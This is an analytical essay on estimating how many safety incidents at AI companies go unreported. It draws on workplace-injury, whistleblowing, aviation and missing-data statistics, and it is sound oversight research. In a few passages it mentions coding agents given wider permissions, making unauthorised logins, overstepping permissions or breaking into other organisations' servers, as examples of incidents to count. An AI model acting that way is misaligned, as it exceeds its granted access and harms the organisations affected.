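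In this study, the source of the earlier figures on safety climate, company records captured 19% of eligible injuries where the climate was poor and 53% where it was good. If two such companies logged the same number of injuries, the one with the poor climate would actually have had about 2.8 times as many. If it had only twice as many, it would log fewer injuries than the other company and look safer.

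Somebody had reported these injuries to the insurance programme, so the gap partly reflects what employers chose not to record, and not only what workers didn't report. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues found a similar gap at four health care facilities, where the official logs accounted for only a third of the workers' compensation records.

A poor climate may not be what caused these construction companies to leave injuries out of their logs, because climate was not assigned at random. Different trades have different injuries, and a strained back is easier to leave out than a broken leg. The missing entries may also cause the poor rating, if workers rate the climate as poor because they see a manager leave injuries out. This uncertainty matters a great deal to a company that hopes to raise reporting by improving its climate, but less to someone who only wants to compare two logs, because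 the records are less complete where the climate is poor, whatever the cause.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is by far the largest of these studies. It analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms, using data from the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Firms with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the next year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%.

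Firms with more reports did not face more lawsuits, though they should have if the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems. This is decent evidence against treating a high number of hotline reports as a sign of a bad company. It is weaker evidence that the hotline prevented lawsuits. Firms that used the system actively tended to be older and more profitable, and firms with weaker governance used it less, so good management could explain why active users had many reports and few lawsuits. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of wrongdoing, since someone has to discover the wrong and decide to sue.

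The comparison also applies only loosely to AI safety, since human resources complaints, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9% of the reports and workplace safety 8.1%. The evidence is about differences between firms, so it doesn't show that a sudden doubling of reports within one firm is good news.

Some executives nevertheless want the number to be as low as possible. An article on the study that NAVEX Global (2018) reproduced says many leadership teams had a "goal" of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling its employees that the hotline exists. NAVEX sells hotlines and has an interest in this argument, but neglected reporting systems are fairly common. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites a field study of almost 250 firms that found at least one obstacle to using the reporting system in 20% of cases, such as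 a disconnected phone line or an email that bounced. An AI company that receives no reports should probably first check that its hotline works.

### Checking against events that are too visible to hide

One way to tell whether incidents or only reporting has changed is to check whether the number of incidents that people can't conceal has changed too. Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, used deaths. Recorded workplace accidents fall in recessions, perhaps because people work less frantically and firms hire fewer beginners, or perhaps because workers who fear for their jobs don't report minor injuries. Deaths should fall too if work became safer, but should stay level if workers only reported less, because workers' fear for their jobs doesn't affect whether a death is reported.

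They tested this with 314 annual observations from 16 OECD countries, controlling for fixed differences between countries, changes common to all countries in a given year, and a separate trend in each country. The elasticity of the non-fatal accident rate with respect to unemployment was −0.32, so a 10% rise in the unemployment rate, say from 5% to 5.5%, went with a fall of about 3% in recorded non-fatal accidents. For fatal accidents the elasticity was −0.03, not distinguishable from zero.

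By these estimates, when unemployment doubles, recorded non-fatal accidents change by a factor of 2^−0.32, or 0.80, and deaths by a factor of 2^−0.03, or 0.98. If deaths track the true number of accidents, the count identity implies that the reporting probability changes by a factor of 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82, so nearly all of the apparent improvement in safety is a fall in reporting.

Working hours and new hiring made no measurable difference to either rate. The effect of unemployment was also stronger in countries with low unemployment benefits, where losing a job is worse, and benefits seem unlikely to change how dangerous a factory is. The weakest assumption is that deaths and minor injuries rise and fall together. Long shifts might cause more strained wrists without causing more fatal falls. Deaths are also rare, so their rate is noisy and could hide a modest real effect.

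*Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011), a later study of individual workers in Austrian manufacturing, found that men who had reported an accident in the past year had a monthly risk of losing their job 0.15 percentage points higher than otherwise, against an average of 0.75%. So the fear of losing a job over a report had some basis, although an injured man may also lose his job because he works more slowly. When a firm's dismissal rate rose by one standard deviation, reports of moderate accidents fell by 2.1%, while reports of severe ones, which put the worker in hospital or caused disability or death, showed no such effect. The data included about 60,000 moderate accidents but only about 4,000 severe ones, so an effect on reports of severe accidents would have been harder to detect.

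For an AI company, the calculation would be

*p*₂ / *p*₁ = (*R*₂ / *R*₁) / (*V*₂ / *V*₁),

where *V* is the number of highly visible events, and 1 and 2 are the two periods. It works only if the visible events are a constant fraction of all incidents. If reports rise by 60% and visible events fall by 20%, the formula gives 1.6 / 0.8 = 2, so reporting has doubled.

AI companies have no obvious equivalent of a workplace death.

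| Visible event | Why a company can't easily hide it | What else changes the number |
|---|---|---|
| Public outage | Customers notice within minutes | Traffic and hardware faults |
| Damage to another organisation's systems | The victim can disclose it | The number of customers; secrecy clauses; victims who never trace the cause |
| Outside complaint | The company doesn't control who complains | The number of users; press coverage; how easy it is to complain |
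| Death or serious injury linked to a product | Families, courts and journalists are involved | Very small numbers; long disputes about the cause |

Outages are the easiest to count and probably the least useful. A company could cut outages by a fifth by adding servers in the same year that it gives its coding agents wider permissions and unauthorised logins rise by 60%. If staff keep reporting the same share of those logins, reports also rise by 60%, and the formula gives a doubled reporting rate even though the actual rate hasn't changed.

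Outside complaints have a different problem, because their number also depends on how likely people are to complain. After one widely shared story about a chatbot, thousands of users can complain about behaviour they had previously ignored. Damage to other organisations seems the best of the four measures for incidents involving agents, since the same fault may well lead an agent to break into another organisation's server or overstep its permissions inside its own company. None of the four is much help in detecting dropped safety tests, which can go on for years without visible effects.

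### How a scheme's rewards shape its reports

Reporting schemes also change which incidents people report. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send it confidential accounts of safety problems, and NASA removes the names before adding a report to the public database. Because NASA collects the reports, pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

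In return for a report filed within 10 days, the FAA will normally waive the fine or suspension if it later finds that the pilot broke a rule. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who weren't fit or qualified to fly. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report that has little to do with improving safety. Suppose a suspension would cost her 30 days' pay, and she values the effort of filling in the form at half a day's pay. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the FAA will find out by other means and suspend her, the waiver is worth 6 days' pay, and she files. If she thinks the chance is 1%, the waiver is worth 0.3 days' pay, which is less than the effort of filing, and she needs another motive. So the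 waiver is most attractive for the violations the FAA is most likely to discover on its own. A crew that notices a confusing chart but breaks no rule gains nothing from the waiver.

If the FAA installed better equipment for detecting altitude errors, the same pilot would raise her estimate and start filing reports. Reports of altitude errors would go up even though pilots flew exactly as before.

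The programme warns users against drawing statistical conclusions from its database. Reports are voluntary, NASA doesn't verify each one, and the number of reports on a subject can't show how common the problem is. The reports are useful for finding out that a problem exists and how it comes about, and a few detailed accounts can be enough for that even if they are very unrepresentative.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, set up a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. If such a scheme waived penalties for people who report their own honest mistakes, an engineer who gave a coding agent too much access would have a good reason to report it. The waiver would do little for a researcher whose manager dropped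 a safety test, since she has no penalty to escape. Careless engineers could then be overrepresented in the database, and a reader might wrongly conclude that they cause most AI incidents.

### Rankings of AI companies

Ranking companies by incident count assumes that incidents are equally likely to be reported at every company. If reporting at AI companies differs as much as record keeping did between companies with good and poor climates in the construction study, a company with twice as many recorded incidents as a rival could easily be the safer of the two. AI companies may differ less than that, or more, as Edmondson's hospital units perhaps did. Until someone measures the difference, a count two or three times as high as another company's is poor evidence about which company is safer.

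Companies with the same culture can have different reporting rates because they differ in size or line of business. Safety News Alert, a trade publication, describes a comparison of compensation claims in Washington state with employers' reports to the federal statistics agency. Employers correctly reported 63% of claims at sites with fewer than 50 people and 86% at sites with 1,000 or more. The rate was lowest, at 48%, in information and financial activities. Employers, not workers, failed to report these claims correctly, but a small AI start-up may likewise have nobody assigned to keep records, which would make it look safer.

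Dividing the number of reports by the amount of use corrects for exposure but not for underreporting. The resulting rate is still the true incident rate multiplied by the probability that an incident is reported, so a company can lower it by discouraging reports as well as by preventing incidents. Trout and colleagues plot an index of incidents against an index of usage in an appendix, and they discuss the biases in both.

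Companies would be more tempted to underreport incidents if customers took rankings by incident count seriously. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that employers may leave injuries out of their records because they fear losing bids for new contracts. Over a third of the health practitioners it surveyed said employers or workers had pressured them to provide insufficient treatment so that an injury wouldn't have to be recorded. If government buyers chose AI suppliers by incident count, they would reward low counts, which a manager can achieve more easily by asking for incidents to be filed as ordinary bugs than by having engineers fix the faults.

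### Official summaries

California's SB 53 will produce official figures. From 1 January 2027, it requires two annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the reports of critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which can come from developers or the public. The attorney general must summarise reports from the employees the law specially protects.

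Each of these series has its own reporting probability. Company notifications depend mostly on whether a company knows about an incident, judges that it meets the legal definition and notifies the state. Employee reports depend on whether a fairly small group of safety staff know the law and dare to use it. If employee reports double while company notifications stay level, companies might be failing to notify the state of incidents that their staff then disclose. But employees can also report a breach of a published safety framework that was not a critical safety incident, so both numbers could be accurate.

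The first edition will have nothing earlier to compare with, and the next year or two will be hard to interpret because staff will still be finding out that the channel exists. Reports normally rise in that period if a new scheme is working. The numbers may also be tiny. A doubling from 4 reports one year to 8 the next could be due to chance, because even if nothing had changed, the second year would receive at least 8 of the 12 reports about 19% of the time. Because the summaries are aggregated, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a change comes from the whole industry or a single company.

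### A fall in reports after a dismissal

Suppose that in the six months after publicised dismissals, such as those at OpenAI in October 2026, reports to a company's safety team fall from 50 to 30. The obvious explanation is that the dismissals discouraged staff from reporting, but there are at least three others. The company may have had fewer incidents because it released less or ran fewer agents. The people it dismissed may have filed many of the earlier reports. Or staff may have started reporting to a regulator or a journalist instead.

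The Austrian results suggest comparing incidents that staff could keep quiet about with incidents they couldn't. If cases of damage to outside organisations fell from 10 to 9 in the same period, the earlier formula gives (30/50) / (9/10) = 0.67, a drop of about a third in the reporting probability. This is only a rough estimate, because one or two more visible cases would change it noticeably.

The Austrian estimate of 2.1% concerns ordinary job losses, which make workers worry that an accident on their record will count against them. It shouldn't be used to predict the effect of a dismissal that colleagues believe was a punishment for speaking up. Such a dismissal is a much more direct threat, so it could reduce reports by far more. It could also increase them for a while, if angry colleagues decide to report things they had let pass.

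Other AI companies are a useful comparison because they work with similar technology and deadlines. If reports fall by 40% at the company that dismissed people and by 10% elsewhere, the difference suggests a cause specific to that company. But staff at its competitors read the same news and may also become more wary of reporting, in which case the comparison understates the chilling effect.

### Data that would separate the two explanations

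When a company publishes only its number of reports, readers have to guess what the number means. The company already has, or could easily collect, most of the information they would need.

| Data | If there were fewer incidents | If staff reported fewer of the same incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of agent use, and number of tests and releases | Often falls | No particular change |
| Incidents that outsiders would notice anyway | Fall roughly in line with reports | Stay level |
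| Incidents found in randomly chosen logs | Become rarer | Stay as common, but fewer have a matching report |
| Number of people who report each known incident | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | Stays about the same | Probably rises, if fear is the cause |
| Reports through other channels | Fall as well | May rise |

A drop in the average number of people who report each reported incident is a warning sign that witnesses have become less likely to report. If five people see an incident and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the incidents that get reported at all have 1.8 reports each on average. If the chance falls to 10%, the average falls to 1.2. The average would also fall if a company moved to smaller teams, because fewer people would witness each incident. Safety teams tend to lose this information because they merge duplicate reports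 without recording how many there were.

None of these checks is conclusive alone, and some can mislead in the same direction. For example, a company that cuts its use of agents for fear of another scandal may also have frightened its staff, so that both incidents and staff's willingness to report them fall. Random inspection of logs is the most informative check in the table because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak, but it can only find incidents that leave a trace in a log.

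Dates matter as much as the number of reports. A company should record when it changes its reporting form, its definition of an incident, its training or its promises of anonymity. For a few months after any change, it should classify reports under both the old and new definitions. If reports jump in the week that a shorter form appears, the form is the likely reason. An analyst who has only an annual total, without the dates, can't tell whether reports rose because of the new form or because the company's agents became more dangerous.

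## How large the error can be: weights, bounds and sensitivity analysis

If a company's reports understate the share of incidents that are serious, its board will want to know whether the true share is slightly higher than the reported one or three times as high. The size of the error depends on why some incidents went unreported, which no one can fully determine from the reports alone. Some methods correct the figures by assuming a reason. Others give the range of values that would be possible whatever the reason, or show how far an assumption has to shift before a conclusion changes.

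### Why a report is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on, a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976).

Reports are **missing at random** if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the incident or the people involved. If a fault in a company's reporting form deletes one submission in five, for example, the company receives fewer reports, but serious incidents still make up about the same share of them.

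Reports are **missing at random given known traits** if the chance that someone reports an incident depends only on which group they belong to, and the company can identify the groups. For example, contractors who have no login for the reporting form might report 20% of the incidents they see, while permanent staff report 50%. If contractors see mostly minor incidents, the reports will overstate the share of incidents that are serious. The company can correct for this as long as each group reports the same share of its serious incidents as of its minor ones.

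Reports are **missing because of the incident itself** if the chance of reporting an incident depends on what happened in it, even among people with the same known traits. A researcher might report a safety test that crashed but say nothing about one that her manager cancelled. Her team, job and seniority are the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the missing report.

The standard names for these types are "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "missing not at random". In a statistics paper, "missing at random" usually means missing at random once known traits are accounted for. Even specialists have used the term loosely, and *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) lists several who cited Rubin for a definition that differs from his.

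An analyst can check whether known traits predict which data are missing. If they do, the data are not missing completely at random. But Carpenter and Smuk explain in *Missing data* that no analysis of the same data can definitively distinguish data missing at random from data missing not at random, because that would require the missing values. For example, a company can see that its product engineers answer a survey less often than its safety staff do, but not whether the engineers who didn't answer had more to report than those who did.

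### An example with 1,000 incidents

Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents in a year, and its staff are three times as likely to report a minor one as a serious one.

| | Minor | Serious | All | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Reporting probability | 30% | 10% | 28% | n/a |
| Reported incidents | 270 | 10 | 280 | 3.6% |

The reports put the serious share at 3.6% when it is really 10%. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits an error of this kind into three factors:

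reported share − true share = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* = 0.28 is the share of incidents that staff report, and *σ* = √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 for a serious incident and 0 for a minor one. *ρ* is the correlation between being reported and being serious. A negative *ρ* means the reports understate the share of incidents that are serious.

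The correlation *ρ* is calculated by comparing the share of incidents that are both serious and reported with the share expected if severity made no difference to reporting. The actual share is 10 in 1,000, or 0.01, and the expected share is 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.028. Dividing the difference, −0.018, by the product of the two standard deviations, √(0.28 × 0.72) = 0.449 and 0.3, gives a correlation of −0.134. The error is −0.134 × 1.604 × 0.3 = −0.064, or 6.4 percentage points, which is the gap between 3.6% and 10%.

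A correlation of −0.13 is more than halfway to the worst possible value, even though it looks negligible. If staff report 28% of incidents and 10% of all incidents are serious, the correlation can't go below −0.21, which it would reach if staff reported no serious incidents.

The identity is algebraic, so it needs no statistical assumptions, but it requires reports to describe severity correctly. If staff play down a serious incident to make it easier to report, they add an error that the formula doesn't cover.

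Collecting more reports of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. If the company had 10,000 incidents and the same reporting rates, it would receive 2,800 reports, and 3.6% of them would still be serious. A standard 95% confidence interval would shrink from 1.4–5.7% to 2.9–4.3%, making the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox". *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, documents it in a COVID-19 vaccination survey with about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, the survey's estimate of uptake was 70%, while the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021).

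Meng also estimates the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate as a biased dataset. The approximate formula is *f* / ((1 − *f*)*ρ*²), which gives 22 for the 280 reports. It also gives 22 for 2,800 reports from 10,000 incidents. A small random audit could therefore give the board a more accurate estimate of the serious share than thousands of voluntary reports. However, finding 22 incidents by random inspection could mean reading thousands of logs, and the audit would miss incidents that leave no trace.

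The identity is hard to use mainly because nobody can calculate *ρ* from the reports alone. They contain only reported incidents, so there are no unreported ones to compare them with. Meng suggests borrowing a value from a similar dataset where the truth came out later. The hospital study by the US health department's inspectors, for example, implies a correlation between severity and reporting of about −0.02. An analyst who applied that value to the 280 reports, and also knew that they covered 28% of incidents, would raise the estimated serious share only from 3.6% to 4.2%. This correction would be far too small because the staff in this example are much more reluctant to report serious incidents than the hospital staff were.

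### Weighting by team or seniority

Weighting counts answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. To calculate the weights, a company has to know how large each group should be. For a staff survey, it can use its list of employees. Weighting is less suited to ordinary incident reports, because the company knows how many people are in each team but not how many incidents they saw. Weighting by headcount would assume that incidents per person are the same in every team.

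Suppose a company asks all 200 of its technical staff whether they saw an incident in the past year that nobody reported. Of these, 120 answer, and 30 of them say yes.

| | Staff | Answered | Said yes | Share saying yes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineers | 100 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Safety staff | 100 | 80 | 14 | 17.5% | 0.75 |
| Everyone | 200 | 120 | 30 | 25% | n/a |

Product engineers make up half of the staff but only a third of the answers, so each of their answers gets a weight of 1.5 (0.5 divided by 0.333). Each answer from safety staff gets a weight of 0.75. Weighting raises the share from 25% to 29%. Weights for seniority, or for combinations of team and seniority, work the same way.

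The correction assumes that the 60 product engineers who didn't answer resemble the 40 who did, and likewise for safety staff. This assumption is false if people stayed silent because of what they saw. Suppose 42 of the 60 silent engineers and 8 of the 20 silent safety staff had seen an unreported incident. The true share is then (30 + 42 + 8) / 200 = 40%, and the weighted estimate is 11 percentage points too low. Dividing the staff into smaller groups won't remove the error if people who saw an incident are still less likely to answer than others in their group.

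A weighted figure implies a rate among the people who did not respond, and a manager can check whether that rate is believable. Here, the weighted figure implies that 34% of the 80 non-respondents saw an unreported incident. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, did this check for a US survey in which 78.0% of respondents had a job. Weighting raised the figure to 79.6%, which could be right only if 86.7% of non-respondents had a job. Earlier research had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to have jobs than people who stayed, so the weights may have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

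A result that hardly changes under weighting can still be very biased, because weights have no effect if the traits behind them are unrelated to the answers. Horowitz and Manski think this may explain some of the many cases in which researchers find similar weighted and unweighted estimates. There is also direct evidence that weighting can leave a large bias. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked a labour market survey to administrative records covering the whole population, so they could see how non-respondents were doing. Participants and non-participants differed greatly, even after a correction for observable characteristics.

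Weighting survey responses by every available trait can increase bias. Suppose some staff attended an optional talk on whistleblowing because they distrust management, which also makes them less likely to answer surveys. Others attended because they work on a risky project, which makes them more likely to have seen an incident. If distrust and project risk are unrelated across the company, people who don't answer are as likely to have seen an incident as people who do, so the unweighted survey is unbiased. Among attendees, however, people on safe projects are mostly distrustful and therefore less likely to answer. The attendees who do answer have thus seen more incidents than attendees in general, so weighting by attendance introduces bias.

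Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, show that this can happen even when the extra trait is known for everyone. They recommend using traits that affect either the thing being measured or the chance that it is missing, and leaving out traits that are merely associated with either. In their data on changes in sexual identity in Stockholm, their analysis indicated that income should be left out, and including it made the estimated effects too small. A company that weights a staff survey should therefore be able to explain how each trait it uses affects what people see or whether they answer.

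### Heckman's selection model

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats selection bias as the result of omitting a variable from a regression. His method can handle data that are missing because of the incident itself, but it needs a variable that affects whether people report without affecting what they have to report.

Suppose the survey also asks staff to score the riskiest event they saw during the year from 0 to 100. The model has two equations:

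score = *βx* + *u*

a person answers if *γx* + *δz* + *v* > 0.

The known traits, such as team and seniority, are *x*, and the variable that affects only whether people answer is *z*. Unobserved factors that affect a person's score go into *u*, and those that affect whether she answers go into *v*. If an alarming event raises someone's score and also makes her afraid to answer, *u* is high when *v* is low, and the people who answer have lower scores on average than the staff as a whole.

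Heckman's method estimates how far *u* is from zero, on average, among people who answer. If *u* and *v* follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), that average is *cλ*, where *c* depends on how closely *u* and *v* are related and *λ* is calculated from a person's chance of answering. *λ* is 0.64 for someone with a 60% chance and 0.20 for someone with a 90% chance, and it approaches zero as the chance approaches certainty. The analyst first estimates everyone's chance of answering, then adds *λ* to an ordinary regression as if it were another trait.

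For example, a company could randomly choose half of its staff and offer them half a day off for completing the survey. Suppose 90% of them answer, with an average score of 38, while 60% of the others answer, with an average of 34. Because the company chose the groups at random, both groups should have seen much the same events. Writing *m* for the true average, the model gives 38 = *m* + 0.195*c* and 34 = *m* + 0.644*c*. Solving these gives *c* = −8.9 and *m* = 39.7. The average across all the answers is 36, so the survey understates how risky the events were.

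Without the offer of time off, the analyst would have to calculate *λ* from the same traits that predict the score. If senior engineers gave low scores, the analyst could hardly tell from the model whether they had seen fewer risky events or those who had seen them hadn't answered. Only the assumed bell curve would separate the two explanations, and analysts rarely have good reason to trust its exact shape. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, says researchers recognise that models of this kind perform poorly without a suitable variable.

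Bailey calls that variable a response instrument and sets two conditions for it. Among people with the same known traits, it must influence whether they respond and have no direct relationship with the outcome. His own method, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, also works if the instrument affects response in the same way for people with different outcomes. Personnel records contain two obvious candidates for the instrument.

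Visa status probably meets the condition about influencing responses, because an employee whose right to stay in the country depends on her job loses more if she is dismissed. But visa holders may be concentrated in certain technical roles, and security rules could keep them off some projects, so they may not see the same incidents as their colleagues. Comparing people in the same role and on the same project would reduce this problem. Even then, the threat of losing a visa would affect reports of incidents serious enough to get someone dismissed more than reports of minor ones.

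**Vested equity**, the shares an employee has already earned, is a worse candidate. It builds up with time at the company, and long-serving staff often run larger projects where more can go wrong. Its effect on reporting is also unclear. Employees normally keep vested shares after a dismissal, so someone with few shares left to earn should have less to fear, but OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 put vested shares at risk too. Comparing the same employees just before and just after a large block of shares vests would be more convincing, because their projects are unlikely to change that week. An analyst would still have to check that people weren't delaying reports until their shares vested.

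A company can avoid many of these problems by creating its own instrument through random assignment, as in the example with half a day off. Bailey describes pollsters in Wisconsin who offered $30 to a randomly chosen group. But random assignment doesn't ensure that the offer affects everyone in the same way. A shorter form might bring in many minor incidents that nobody had time to write up, but few serious ones that people were afraid to mention. Stronger anonymity could do the opposite, as in the earlier example where it raised reporting of serious incidents much more than of minor ones. This unequal effect makes anonymity valuable but also makes it a poor instrument, because the extra serious reports could lead the model to overestimate how serious the still-missing incidents are.

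Bailey applied his method to a 2019 US survey and found support for Donald Trump in the Midwest 10 points higher than with conventional weighting. He doesn't claim that such a gap proves the weighted figure wrong, since a flawed instrument could also produce it.

Some companies may prefer to compare people who answered immediately with people who needed a reminder, which requires no random offer. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a correction along these lines. Suppose 16 of the first 80 respondents in the staff survey (20%) said they had seen an unreported incident, as did 14 of the 40 who answered after a reminder (35%). If the trend continued, the rate would be 50% among the 80 who never answered and 35% among all 200 staff. But the trend may not continue. Dutz and colleagues found that incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of participants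 in opposite directions, so the answers of people who respond to one kind of encouragement may be a poor guide to the answers of people who ignore every kind.

### Bounds on the true share

An analyst can calculate the result under the most extreme answers non-respondents could have given, instead of guessing what they would have said. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, although Horowitz and Manski note that three statisticians had used the same kind of calculation in 1954 to assess non-response in the Kinsey survey of sexual behaviour.

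In the staff survey, 30 of 200 people said they had seen an unreported incident and 80 didn't answer. If none of the 80 had seen one, the true share is 30/200, or 15%. If all of them had, it is 110/200, or 55%. The true share lies between these bounds if everyone who answered told the truth.

The bounds are 40 percentage points apart because 40% of staff didn't answer. A survey of 2,000 people with the same response rate would have bounds just as far apart. In the employment survey that Horowitz and Manski analysed, the bounds were 63.6% and 82.1%, and the margin for sampling error around each was about one percentage point. They conclude that sampling error is usually a secondary concern unless the sample is quite small or almost everyone responds.

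Knowing the direction of the bias narrows the range. If non-respondents are at least as likely as respondents to have seen an unreported incident, then at least 25% of the 80 non-respondents, or 20 people, saw one. The lower bound rises to 50/200, or 25%, and the upper bound stays at 55%. If non-respondents are at most as likely as respondents to have seen one, the range is 15% to 25%.

| Assumption about the 80 non-respondents | True share |
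|---|---|
| None | 15–55% |
| At least as likely as respondents to have seen one | 25–55% |
| At least as likely, but no more than twice as likely | 25–35% |
| At most as likely | 15–25% |

Suppose a board has decided to pay for an outside audit if at least 20% of staff have seen an unreported incident. The range of 15% to 55% leaves the decision open, but the range of 25% to 55%, though still wide, is enough to justify the audit. The assumption about direction needs evidence, because the opposite assumption would leave the board undecided. The narrower range is reasonable if frightened staff tend to avoid the survey, but it could easily be wrong if staff with grievances are the most eager to take part.

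Bounds also help prevent overconfident comparisons. If 90% of staff at a second company answered and 20% of them said yes, its true share would be between 18% and 28%. That range is within the first company's, so the surveys can't show which company has the bigger problem. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) used bounds to study how missing and inaccurate answers affect comparisons of poverty rates in ten European countries.

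Bounds are nearly useless for the 280 incident reports. Even an analyst who knew that there had been 1,000 incidents could say only that between 1% and 73% were serious, because none or all of the 720 unreported ones might have been. Assuming that severity makes staff less likely to report narrows the range only to 3.6% to 73%, so the analyst needs a stronger assumption to reach a practical conclusion.

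### Finding where a conclusion reverses

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation under different assumptions to see which of them change the conclusion. Medical researchers have tended to neglect it. Carpenter and Smuk cite a review of 71 papers from four leading journals, which found partly missing outcomes in 89% and a sensitivity analysis in only 21%.

For the share of serious incidents, the important assumption is the ratio *k* between the reporting probabilities for serious and minor incidents. If *k* is 0.5, staff are half as likely to report a serious incident as a minor one. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the number of serious incidents divided by the number of minor ones:

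true odds = reported odds / *k*.

The company in the example received 10 serious reports and 270 minor ones, so the reported odds are 10/270, or 0.037. Suppose it tells its board that fewer than 5% of its incidents are serious.

| *k* | True serious share | Is it below 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | Yes |
| 1 | 3.6% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 5.0% | Borderline |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | No |
| 0.33 | 10% | No |
| 0.1 | 27% | No |

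A share of 5% corresponds to odds of 5/95, or 0.053, so the conclusion reverses when *k* falls below 0.037/0.053, or 0.70. The board now only needs to judge whether staff could plausibly be less than 70% as likely to report a serious incident as a minor one, which it can do without knowing the exact value of *k*.

Evidence from other settings gives a rough idea of which values of *k* are plausible. In the hospital study *k* was 0.91, but with so few reported events it could have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. It was probably 4 or more for family doctors reporting drug reactions, and about 1.7 for US police figures on aggravated and simple assault in 2024. Most of this evidence suggests that the claim is correct, but the hospital data are also compatible with a *k* below 0.70, which would overturn it. A claim that fewer than 10% of incidents are serious would be safer, since only a *k*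 below 0.33 would overturn it.

In the example, though, *k* is a third, which is outside the range found in hospitals. An analyst who tested only ratios in that range would have missed the true value. At a company where staff have watched colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over disclosure, it would be sensible to test much lower values, at least for incidents that could lead to reprisals.

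The claim could also be wrong by chance, because it rests on only ten serious reports. If 14 of the 280 reports had been serious, the reported share would be 5% even without bias. An analyst should therefore give the ratio at which the conclusion reverses for a few nearby counts as well as for the observed count.

Claims about change can withstand more bias than claims about a level. Suppose the company receives 300 reports the next year and 6 are serious. The reported odds fall from 10/270 to 6/294, which is 55% of their earlier value. If *k* is the same in both years, the true odds fall by the same proportion, even if *k* is tiny. The true share of serious incidents would have risen only if *k* fell below 55% of its earlier value, for instance from 0.8 to 0.4. A widely publicised dismissal could conceivably cause such a drop, but a slightly longer reporting form probably wouldn't, so the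 analyst should look at what happened between the two years. With so few serious reports, the fall in reported odds could also be due to chance.

The ratio of the serious to the minor reporting rate, *k*, is enough to estimate the share of incidents that are serious, but not the number of incidents. If staff report 10% of serious incidents and 30% of minor ones, the 280 reports represent 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are serious. If they report 2% and 6%, the same reports represent 5,000 incidents, of which 500 are serious. In both cases *k* is a third and the serious share is 10%, so the board cannot use *k* to determine whether the company had 1,000 incidents or 5,000.

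## Estimating unreported incidents from a second source

To estimate how many incidents a company had in total, its board needs a second source, such as the company's system logs. The most direct way to use one is to search a sample of its records thoroughly for incidents, then check how many of those incidents the staff had reported.

### Auditing a sample of records

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm from medical care at three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes: voluntary reporting systems, automated checks of discharge codes, and a systematic review of patient files. The comparison used a random sample of 795 adult patients admitted in October 2004. In the file review, trained staff looked for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory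 result or the use of an antidote, and investigated whether the patient had come to harm. A physician had to confirm each finding.

| Method | Events found | Share of all 393 events |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 90.1% |
| Automated checks | 35 | 8.9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% |

The three counts add up to 393, so no event appears under two methods. If the researchers credited each event to only one method, the reporting systems may have held more than four of them. But a separate check at one hospital supports the low count from voluntary reporting. A team there examined all the hospital's records on each patient, including financial and later health records. The record review had identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, and the voluntary reporting system none.

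The definition of harm was broad and included unpreventable events, which staff may not have thought of as incidents. This may partly explain why the share is so much lower than the 14% in the later study of Medicare patients. All of the researchers also had ties to the institute that developed the review method and partly funded the study. Those ties seem unlikely to explain a gap of 354 to 4, but a hospital with no stake in the method might have found a smaller gap.

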